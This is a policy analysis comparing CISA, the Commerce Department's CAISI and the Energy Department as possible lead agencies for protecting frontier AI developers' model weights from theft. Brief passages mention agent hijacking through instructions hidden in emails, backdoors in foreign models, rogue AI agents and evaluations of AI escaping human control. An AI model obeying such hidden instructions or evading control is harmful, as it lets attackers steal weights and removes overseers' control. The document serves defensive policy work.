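CISA also has a formal role in the White House's AI work. According to the Brennan Center, the June executive order made it one of three agencies responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force in the fall.

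CISA's current hiring may not add much AI expertise. Andersen's hiring priorities are the agency's operational, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and its regional field staff. These are sensible after the summer's attacks on water systems, but none is specific to AI. LoSapio told senators he would bring in the national laboratories, which suggests he would borrow some of the expertise.

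### CISA's record before the cuts

Restoring CISA to its 2024 size would not necessarily make it a good lead agency. Axios reports that some experts doubted its effectiveness before the cuts. GAO's findings about unmeasured sectors, late guidance and an incomplete template for AI risk assessments support part of this criticism.

CISA's list of the country's most important infrastructure was another disappointment. The Congressional Research Service reports that when GAO looked at the list in 2022, CISA and others who dealt with it said the results were "of little use." Some states had declined to contribute because of the cost and technical difficulty. Several said they lacked the expertise to estimate what would happen if a complex system failed. A list of frontier AI developers would be much easier to draw up, but CISA would have the same difficulty estimating the consequences of a theft.

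CISA's defenders mostly answer that the government needs the agency's work and should strengthen the agency. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing and industry was responding, but now lacks "the bench strength." Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wants the agency to work with frontier developers and infrastructure companies to find and fix the most serious software flaws.

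Former officials are sympathetic to their old institutions, so the reaction of companies is better evidence. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that infrastructure companies felt blindsided when DHS shut down the framework for meetings with industry in 2025. Many lost threat intelligence and security support they had come to rely on. Their reaction suggests that the help was useful.

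CISA's critics and defenders can both be right, because the agency seems to have been better at providing services, such as scanning networks and warning victims, than at planning or measuring results. Those services are its best-documented strength, but they are less useful to AI developers than to most of the companies it serves. A small utility benefits greatly from a free network scan. A frontier developer can scan its own network, and would need CISA for intelligence about foreign spies and an independent judgment of its defenses.

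### Confidential talks and ANCHOR-CI

A lead agency needs a way to discuss weaknesses with several companies at once. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was mainly a legal arrangement, made this possible for almost 20 years. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, balance their membership and keep public records. Congress had allowed DHS to exempt some groups from these rules, and DHS used that power to let industry councils meet officials privately and at short notice.

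Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. The industry councils could no longer give officials collective advice without triggering the public meeting rules. CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA each still had their own program for working with companies on cyber threats, but none replaced the councils as a regular forum, according to *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former CISA employee.

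The replacement took more than a year. DHS established ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, on July 1, 2026, for an initial two years. CISA manages it and can create four types of council.

| Type of council | Purpose | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Replaces the old industry council in each sector | Add frontier developers to information technology |
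| Cross-sector | Threats or dependencies that affect several sectors | Attacks that use AI; failures of a widely used model |
| Industry | Groups of companies that don't fit neatly into one sector | Frontier developers with their cloud and chip suppliers |
| Regional | Risks in one part of the country | Power and communications for a cluster of data centers |

An industry council would probably be most useful for protecting model weights. Suppose a developer finds that a foreign intelligence service has tampered with the software in a common type of network switch. The developer could tell the council in a private meeting that same week. Other developers could then check their switches, the manufacturer could start working on a fix, and the NSA could say whether it had seen the method elsewhere. Without the exemption, the developer could still call CISA, but a joint discussion that produced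 advice for the government might require public notice.

ANCHOR-CI also makes it easier to include AI companies. According to AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals, members can come from "emerging industries." The old councils' membership could stagnate, and each sector's rules could keep newcomers out. CISA's director now approves and removes council members directly. This could let frontier developers join quickly, though a company might be less willing to criticize an agency whose director can remove it.

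The protection for confidential talks is incomplete. The councils' records are still subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer would have to rely on that law's exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. ANCHOR-CI also depends on an exemption granted by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Companies that saw Noem abruptly end CIPAC in 2025 will know that a later secretary could end ANCHOR-CI the same way.

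HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that DHS's founding notice for the new system lacked the provisions on governance, ethics, membership lists and recordkeeping that CIPAC's charter had contained. DHS apparently meant to put them in later bylaws. CISA was still setting up the system in September, and it is unclear whether CISA has created a council for AI developers.

### The planned AI information sharing center

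The government has also planned an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create it. It would be the first such center for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings about new threats, such as flaws in models or malware that operates by itself, and to brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure companies.

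Progress has been slow. Before Andersen became acting director in February 2026, he said that agencies were still reviewing a draft memo and there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reports. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group."

Meanwhile, in July, the White House announced a federal group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group might do much of what infrastructure companies wanted from the center. It would be less useful for protecting weights, because a developer can't learn from a list of software flaws which contractor a foreign service is trying to recruit or how a thief got into a competitor's network. An AI-ISAC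 could still provide that information if its members trusted each other enough to admit to break-ins.

Andersen puts working relationships ahead of formal designations. By that standard, CISA can't claim the lead on AI developers' security just because those developers are in one of its sectors.

### How CISA does on the six tests

CISA does best on the absence of conflicting duties and worst on knowledge of frontier AI.

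| Test | CISA's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can't make developers improve their defenses; a pending rule may require them to report incidents | Weak |
| Money and staff | A third of staff gone; some hiring under way; further cuts proposed | Weak |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | No chief AI officer as of May; helped lead the October guidance on sandboxes | Weak |
| Knowledge of espionage and protective security | Helps victims of state hackers and inspects physical sites, but relies on other agencies for intelligence | Moderate |
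| Trust and access | Long experience with industry, damaged in 2025; no early access to Mythos | Uncertain |
| Freedom from conflicting duties | Does not promote the AI industry or collect foreign intelligence | Strong |

CISA has few conflicting interests, which is an advantage. It has no reason to hide a software flaw so that the government can use it against another country, and its success doesn't depend on foreign sales of American models. It also has little power to punish developers, so their engineers could speak fairly openly to its staff.

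Yet CISA's experience is largely in helping organizations recover from attacks and fix known weaknesses. LoSapio described the agency as "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system." This approach suits a utility that needs to restart its pumps, but nobody can recover model weights once a foreign intelligence service has copied them. A lead agency for AI developers would have to do most of its work before any emergency, by studying systems that appear to work normally.

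CISA could develop this ability with a protected budget for a few dozen specialists and written agreements to borrow others. Its biggest problem might then be political. President Trump has been hostile to CISA since it defended the 2020 election, and that hostility contributed to the cuts, though it has nothing to do with how well CISA protects infrastructure. Developers need two or three years to build the strongest defenses, and they would have reason to doubt that CISA's staff or instructions would stay the same for that long.

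## The Commerce Department as the lead agency

The Commerce Department leads none of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so it has no record as a lead agency for GAO to audit. It is a candidate because it contains CAISI, the civilian government's main body for testing frontier models. CAISI's staff probably understand these models much better than CISA's do, but they have a small budget and have published little about protecting model weights from theft.

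### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It was part of NIST, and its first job was to develop ways to measure AI risks and to promote good practice. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

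Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI officially became CAISSI in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models, helps write voluntary standards, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary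 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Commerce hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting head since then.

It is also unclear who directs CAISI's staff. Officially, CAISI reports to NIST's director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to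 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than Congress gave EPA for its work as lead agency for water. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay and overhead, the whole budget would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computers. In late September, none of the six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* was hiring.

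Congress might improve this with a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if it passes, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

### Agreements with developers

In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release and provide for joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Commerce had already renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAISI now has formal agreements with most of the leading American developers.

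All of these agreements are voluntary and politically delicate. Commerce soon removed its press release about the three new ones, and Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) cites a report that the reason was "sensitivities within the White House."

CAISI's best-known publications are its evaluations of Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to produce. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The Associated Press reports that the center has since stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The claim that the center has stopped publishing research seems too broad, because NIST's list of its output includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a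 task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

A lead agency would have to keep most of its findings about a developer's security private, because a public list of weaknesses would help attackers.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

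CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to make sure a setup error wasn't lowering the model's results. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, having chosen the benchmarks before seeing any results. Two were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained their models on the questions. CAISI built one of these two, PortBench.

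| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
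| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall rating, all nine benchmarks | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

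1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so the chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and rises as ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

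The eight-month figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, including all three in mathematics, and its low rating comes mostly from the first three benchmarks in the table. CAISI had good reason to include those, because private or very difficult tests are harder to prepare for. But a different reasonable selection could have moved the estimate by some months.

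The evaluation required people who could run a very large model, write original tests, do the statistics and notice when a developer had chosen benchmarks that made its model look good. CAISI also reported results that favored DeepSeek, whose model cost less to run than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

A lead agency could use these skills to estimate how much harm a theft would do. If the best Chinese models are eight months behind, a Chinese developer that obtained a leading American model's weights could close most of that gap at once. CAISI could update the estimate with each major release. GAO's audit suggests that most lead agencies would struggle to do this.

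### Testing a model and defending its developer

CAISI learns very little from its tests about how likely a theft is. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with American ones, explains that CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights but reached the American models through the same kind of online connection that customers use. CAISI's staff could complete every test without learning where OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its weights, who can copy them or how the companies would notice an intruder.

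The GLM-5.2 assessment is better evidence that developers trust CAISI. CAISI tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the external safeguards that block dangerous requests from the public. CISA, by contrast, was left out when other agencies first got access to Mythos. But letting officials test a model without these safeguards is much less risky for a developer than giving them its security logs and network diagrams.

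Some of CAISI's knowledge would carry over. Its cyber team measures how well models can attack software. One benchmark scores how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. People who run such tests know what AI-assisted attackers can do, which helps in planning a defense.

CAISI's agent security team studies hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Developers use AI agents for much of their own engineering, so a hijacked agent with access to a model's weights could help an attacker steal them. CAISI is probably the best civilian agency to judge that risk.

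No office there is obviously responsible for most of the other work. None of CAISI's six teams has a stated role in inspecting buildings, vetting employees, examining chips for tampering or hunting for intruders in a company's network. CAISI works with the intelligence agencies, but its public evaluations are unclassified. In the earlier example of judging a developer's weight storage, CAISI could probably supply the AI infrastructure engineer and help the attack team, but the counterintelligence officer and the physical security inspector would have to come from elsewhere.

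### What NIST has published on protecting weights

NIST has more experience with security than CAISI. NIST wrote the cybersecurity framework that GAO used to judge the lead agencies, and it sets the federal government's encryption standards, so it has expert cryptographers. It has only gradually applied this experience to AI developers.

An early example is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The guide, which had a CISA co-author, adapts NIST's general advice on secure software to AI and covers protecting weights from unauthorized access. A preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the cybersecurity framework to AI systems in general.

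The most relevant document, the July 2026 draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines threats to the computers that train and run models. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the threats include insiders, tampered firmware and attacks on the links between data centers that train a model together. The draft recommends giving each user and program as little access as possible, checking that access continuously, and using hardware that protects data during computation, all of which would help protect model weights.

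But the draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, which NIST intends to cover in related work. A foreign intelligence service could use any of them to reach a developer's weights. The draft is also a general analysis, and its basic recommendations are far less demanding than the SL5 Task Force's draft requirements.

Other recent work concerns incident response. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. In a November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST says it may also create resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Practice at preserving evidence and calling the right people would also help after a theft of model weights,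 but it would not prevent the theft.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but contracts can make it binding. Wiley Rein points out that federal contracts already require companies to follow some NIST security publications. Developers that want to sell to the government might therefore have to meet a future NIST standard for securing model weights, which would give Commerce some influence over them without a new law.

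Standards also take time to write, and officials can't learn from one whether a particular company is secure. Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST official, acknowledged to Washington Technology in May that NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI.

### Export controls on chips and models

Commerce's strongest legal powers belong to a different part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS controls exports of sensitive American goods and technologies, and it can investigate and fine companies that break its rules. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed those rules several times since.

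BIS briefly extended its controls to model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule from January 2025, required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule also set cyber, physical and personnel security requirements for foreign data centers that wanted large numbers of American chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

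The rule suggests that BIS could make better security a condition of export licenses. A company building a data center abroad may need a license for its chips, and BIS could withhold it until the company had adequate protection for any weights it planned to keep there.

This leverage is much weaker inside the United States, where a developer needs no export license to buy chips or store weights. Export controls also work best against companies that apply for permission, and a foreign intelligence service stealing weights would not apply. BIS can punish the suspected beneficiaries of a theft by restricting their access to American technology. In January 2025, for example, it added Zhipu (now Z.ai) to its list of restricted foreign organizations, citing the company's help to China's military modernization. But Z.ai has since released some of the most capable open models, so such a restriction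 doesn't necessarily stop a company's progress.

BIS investigators know how front companies and smugglers get hold of restricted hardware. That helps them understand who wants American AI technology and how they operate, but finding an intruder in a developer's network requires different expertise.

### Objections to Commerce, and some replies

The budget is the easiest objection to answer. Thirty specialists might be enough for so few developers. At $300,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $9 million a year, which would nearly double CAISI's budget but is a small sum for Congress.

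Commerce's lack of an operational security arm is more serious. Unlike CISA, it has no large team that responds to break-ins at private companies, and unlike the NSA, it does not collect foreign intelligence. It could borrow people from both, and NIST already has an agreement to work with the Energy Department, but Commerce would be borrowing most of the core team that a lead agency should employ itself.

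Commerce also has a duty to promote American industry, and CAISI's mandate includes defending American companies against foreign regulation. Promoting industry fits well with protecting weights up to a point, because a theft hands an American company's main product to a competitor. The two goals conflict when security is expensive or slow. Suppose an inspection finds that a developer should delay a release by three months to rebuild its storage. Officials whose success depends on American companies staying ahead would have a reason to accept a weaker fix. Closer ties to the White House could add to this pressure. The Associated Press reports that some critics worry CAISI's findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry, though others think closer ties could bring the center more prominence and money.

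Developers might also be less open with Commerce because NIST, which has no power to punish them, answers to the same secretary as BIS, which enforces export controls. An engineer who admits to CAISI that weights were left on an insecure server overseas might worry that export investigators will hear about it.

Commerce could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to pass such information to BIS, but it would then lose much of the leverage that makes BIS useful. A later RAND report on AI security standards describes four arrangements between full regulation and pure trust: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, government approval of developers that want federal customers, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government help. CAISI and NIST would fit the second and fourth without becoming regulators, but neither arrangement would let Commerce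 force an unwilling developer to fix a serious weakness.

### How Commerce does on the six tests

| Test | Commerce's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | BIS can set conditions on exports, but nobody in the department can require better defenses at home | Weak to moderate |
| Money and staff | $10 million for CAISI; no permanent director; no teams hiring in September | Weak |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | Original tests and regular evaluations of leading models | Strong |
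| Knowledge of espionage and protective security | NIST's cryptographers and BIS's investigators, but no team that defends companies against spies | Weak to moderate |
| Trust and access | Agreements with most leading developers; tests of models without external safeguards; no known access to the systems that store weights | Moderate |
| Freedom from conflicting duties | Promotes American industry and also enforces export rules against it | Weak |

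Commerce has the knowledge of frontier AI that CISA lacks, while CISA has fewer conflicting duties and more experience helping companies under attack. Commerce could hire security specialists, but Congress would find it harder to give a department created to promote business a reason to slow one of its most successful industries. The administration also seems to see Commerce in a supporting role. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes Commerce only one of the bodies that the agencies in charge of testing frontier models must consult.

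CAISI would be more useful supporting another lead agency than serving as the lead itself. Its staff could estimate what each new model would be worth to a foreign government, and the lead agency could use those estimates to decide which developer to inspect first.

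## The Energy Department as the lead agency

The Energy Department is the risk management agency for the energy sector, runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and guards the designs of American nuclear weapons. It therefore has more of the expertise needed to lead on AI developers' security than CISA or the Commerce Department. But it has no authority over AI developers, works with them mostly on science, and has had at least two break-ins at its nuclear security agency since 2020.

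### Its record with the energy industry

Congress named the department as the energy sector's lead for cybersecurity in 2015, about five years before it put the other lead agencies' duties into statute. The 2015 law also lets the Secretary of Energy order utilities to protect or restore the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency.

In 2018 the department set up a separate office for this work, the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response. Congress gave the office about $200 million for fiscal 2023, roughly 17 times what EPA got for its duties as lead agency for water. Some of that money pays for research and storm preparation, but sector security is clearly one of the office's main jobs.

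The office's best-known program with utilities is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program. A utility that joins places a sensor at the edge of its business network. The sensor sends traffic data to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where analysts compare it with classified intelligence about foreign hackers. If they find a match, they warn the utility, and the industry's information sharing center shares the finding with others without naming the utility. Participating utilities serve about three-quarters of American electricity customers.

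A similar program could help AI developers, who can't check their own network traffic against classified information. But it would catch only some thefts, because a sensor at the edge of the network can't detect an employee photographing a screen, and a developer might withhold data from the government to avoid exposing its customers.

The electricity industry also has mandatory security standards, which most sectors lack. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Violations can cost a utility more than $1 million a day. AWWA wanted roughly this arrangement for water. The commission is formally part of the Energy Department but makes its decisions independently, so the department deserves little credit for the standards.

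GAO has repeatedly criticized the department's planning. In August 2019, it found serious flaws in the department's assessment of cyber risks to the grid. One analysis relied on a model of only part of the grid, as it was around 1980. In March 2021, GAO found that the department's plans did not fully address risks to distribution systems, the local networks that carry power to homes and businesses. These systems had become easier to attack as utilities connected more of their equipment to the internet. Department officials said they had put the high-voltage network first because an attack there could affect far more people.

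That priority was defensible, but the mandatory standards mostly don't cover distribution systems, so no federal agency was doing much to secure them. The department's planning was weakest where it couldn't rely on a regulator, and AI developers have no mandatory standards like the grid's. The department also resisted GAO's requests to measure whether its help against ransomware worked. It seems much better at running technical programs than at planning or evaluating them.

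### What the national laboratories could contribute

The department's main asset is its 17 national laboratories. According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, they employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Outside organizations run all but one of the laboratories under contract, so most of the staff are not on the federal pay scale. The laboratories can therefore pay specialists more than CISA or NIST usually can, though much less than a frontier developer.

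They also have a lot of computing power. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, a set of slides hosted by Idaho National Laboratory, puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second, for about 230 megawatts of electricity. At that speed, the 10^26 operations that several proposed rules use to define an advanced model would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^21) = 25,000 seconds

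or about seven hours. The real time would be much longer, because the machines are at different sites and never reach their full speed. The total may also include machines that are still under construction. The largest private AI data centers use more power than all of these supercomputers together.

This computing power is less of an advantage for a lead agency than it sounds. The sponsors of another bill argued in the *TEST AI Act One Pager* (Sen. Luján's office, 2023) that the department had the government's "strongest technical expertise in AI" and was the only agency with the computing needed to build and test advanced systems. But CAISI has since tested a very large Chinese model on rented cloud servers, and a team inspecting a developer's defenses would mostly need access to the developer's own machines.

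The staff matter more. People who run supercomputers know how thousands of chips exchange data and where copies of a large file end up. The laboratories also employ cryptographers, hardware engineers and teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses. The department has its own intelligence and counterintelligence office because foreign services have been trying to recruit its scientists since the Manhattan Project. It could probably fill every role in the earlier example of judging how a developer stores its weights, which neither CISA nor Commerce could do.

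Much of the Energy Department's practice in guarding nuclear secrets would carry over to AI developers. The department decides who receives its Q and L clearances, which give access to nuclear weapons information and correspond roughly to top secret and secret clearances. People in the most sensitive nuclear jobs also have yearly medical and psychological assessments and random drug tests. If developers adopt the stricter vetting that the SL5 Task Force proposes, the department could draw on decades of experience to tell them what such vetting catches and how employees react.

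But nuclear weapons designs are much easier to isolate than model weights. Only people with clearances need the designs, and they can use them on networks with no connection to the internet. An AI developer has to use its weights to serve millions of customers, and many of its engineers couldn't get a clearance. An inspector who applied a weapons laboratory's rules unchanged could leave the company unable to sell its product.

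### Testing models in secret

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, manages the nuclear weapons stockpile. It also tests whether Anthropic's models would help someone build a bomb. These tests need government experts, because judging a model's answer requires knowing the correct one, which is often classified.

At least one developer has also trusted a laboratory to protect a model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI installed a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. This required much more trust than letting officials use a model over the internet. But the laboratory didn't need to inspect OpenAI's own defenses to run the model.

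The department already has a formal agreement with the government's main civilian testers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Collaborations to Advance Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024) covers joint work between NIST and the department, including NNSA. Under an agreement like this, CAISI could test a model's general abilities while NNSA handles the questions that require nuclear secrets.

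### Bills that would give it AI duties

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed the Department of Energy AI Act in July 2024. The bill would have created at least eight AI research centers at the department's laboratories and required the department to hire and train at least 500 researchers. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the cost as $2.4 billion a year for five years and lists the bill as defunct.

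The Senate bill also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with DHS, Commerce, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. The listed risks included AI systems helping to design nuclear weapons and deceiving human operators. Another, an AI system's vulnerability to "data compromise by malicious cyber actors," nearly covered the theft of model weights. But the program was for research and evaluation, and the bill would not have required developers to improve their security.

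A newer bill is much more forceful. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations and would give the department 90 days to start an evaluation program, which would work as follows:

| Step | What the bill would require |
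|---|---|
| Participation | Every developer of a covered system must take part |
| Disclosure | On request, developers hand over code, training data, weights and details of training |
| Testing | The department offers classified tests, including attacks by expert teams |
| Results | Developers get a formal report on the risks and safety measures |
| Release | A developer that has not complied may not release its system |
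| Penalty | At least $1 million for each day of a violation |
| Advice to Congress | A plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, updated every year |

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. For a company that earns billions of dollars a year, the ban on release would probably be a much stronger threat than the minimum fine.

The bill would give the department far more access to developers than any agency has now. Evaluators would use that access to estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, such as by escaping human control or becoming a weapon for a foreign adversary, rather than to improve developers' security. The bill does not require developers to protect their weights, and it has no rules on how the department must protect the weights it collects.

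That omission could make theft more damaging. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights to a spy in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing all five models in the same year is

0.02^5 ≈ 1 in 300 million

If every developer gives the department a copy of its model, and a spy has a 1 percent chance each year of breaking into where the department stores them, each developer's yearly risk rises to almost 3 percent. The chance of losing all five models rises to about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but the problem exists even if the department's security is better than the developers'. The department could avoid most of the danger by testing models on the developers' premises or by deleting each copy after the test.

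The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that AI agents had broken into real systems and that industry-led evaluations were inadequate. No vote is known to have followed by early December, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it.

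Lawmakers now seem to prefer Commerce. The three serious bills on frontier AI in early December would all put a new regulator there, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee after Democrats take control of the Senate, also wants NIST to set the standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who said that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need "national security expertise." The Energy Department could then serve as a specialist tester, but not as the lead.

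### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI effort, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to science. President Trump launched it through Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. It involves all 17 laboratories and NNSA, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. To do this, the department is connecting its supercomputers, laboratory instruments and scientific data with AI systems on a single platform, and it plans to open parts of the platform to outside researchers and companies.

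GovCIO Media reports that more than 15 agencies, including DHS, had joined the mission by the summer of 2026. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models and direct funding. That is 80 times CAISI's annual budget, although the department cannot spend credits and access on inspectors. The department also says it is helping to prepare 100,000 Americans for science and technology work over the next decade. IFP, a think tank, supports the mission but thinks Congress should insist on clarity about its concrete goals.

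NIST joined through an agreement with the department's Office of Science. NIST's announcement of August 4, 2026 mentions biotechnology, quantum science and new materials as areas for joint work. NIST will also contribute two projects it runs with the nonprofit MITRE. One will use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. The other will develop AI agents that very quickly detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, banks and hospitals and repair the damage.

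The second project could eventually help AI developers too, since a fast agent might stop a thief before they finish transferring a large file out. But the announcement doesn't mention CAISI or the security of AI developers. The agreement makes it easier for the two agencies to work together, though they would still have to negotiate inspections separately.

The platform could also help the department learn about protecting AI, because the department has to keep classified data away from outside users while letting them share some of the same tools. But connecting so many machines, data sets and partners also gives an intruder more ways in.

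### Break-ins at the nuclear security agency

On July 18, 2025, hackers began using a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, to get into the department's systems. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reports that the department's press secretary confirmed a breach of NNSA's network. According to Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025), Microsoft said that three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since as early as July 7. NNSA was one of hundreds of victims.

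The damage seems to have been small. A department spokesperson told ProPublica that the department was "minimally impacted" and knew of no sensitive or classified information that the hackers had compromised. This was an early statement by the victim, but it is plausible, because NNSA keeps its weapons secrets on separate classified networks.

Fortune (2020) reported that NNSA was also among the victims of an earlier hacking campaign linked to Russia. The hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network management software, which thousands of organizations used.

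Both cases show that the department's experience with spies doesn't keep them out of its ordinary office systems. The same attacks got into many other agencies and companies, including DHS, so neither case shows that the department is unusually careless. But its exposure would matter a great deal if it led on AI developers, because its files would list each company's weaknesses. It would need to keep those files on classified networks from the start, even though this would make them harder to share with the companies' engineers.

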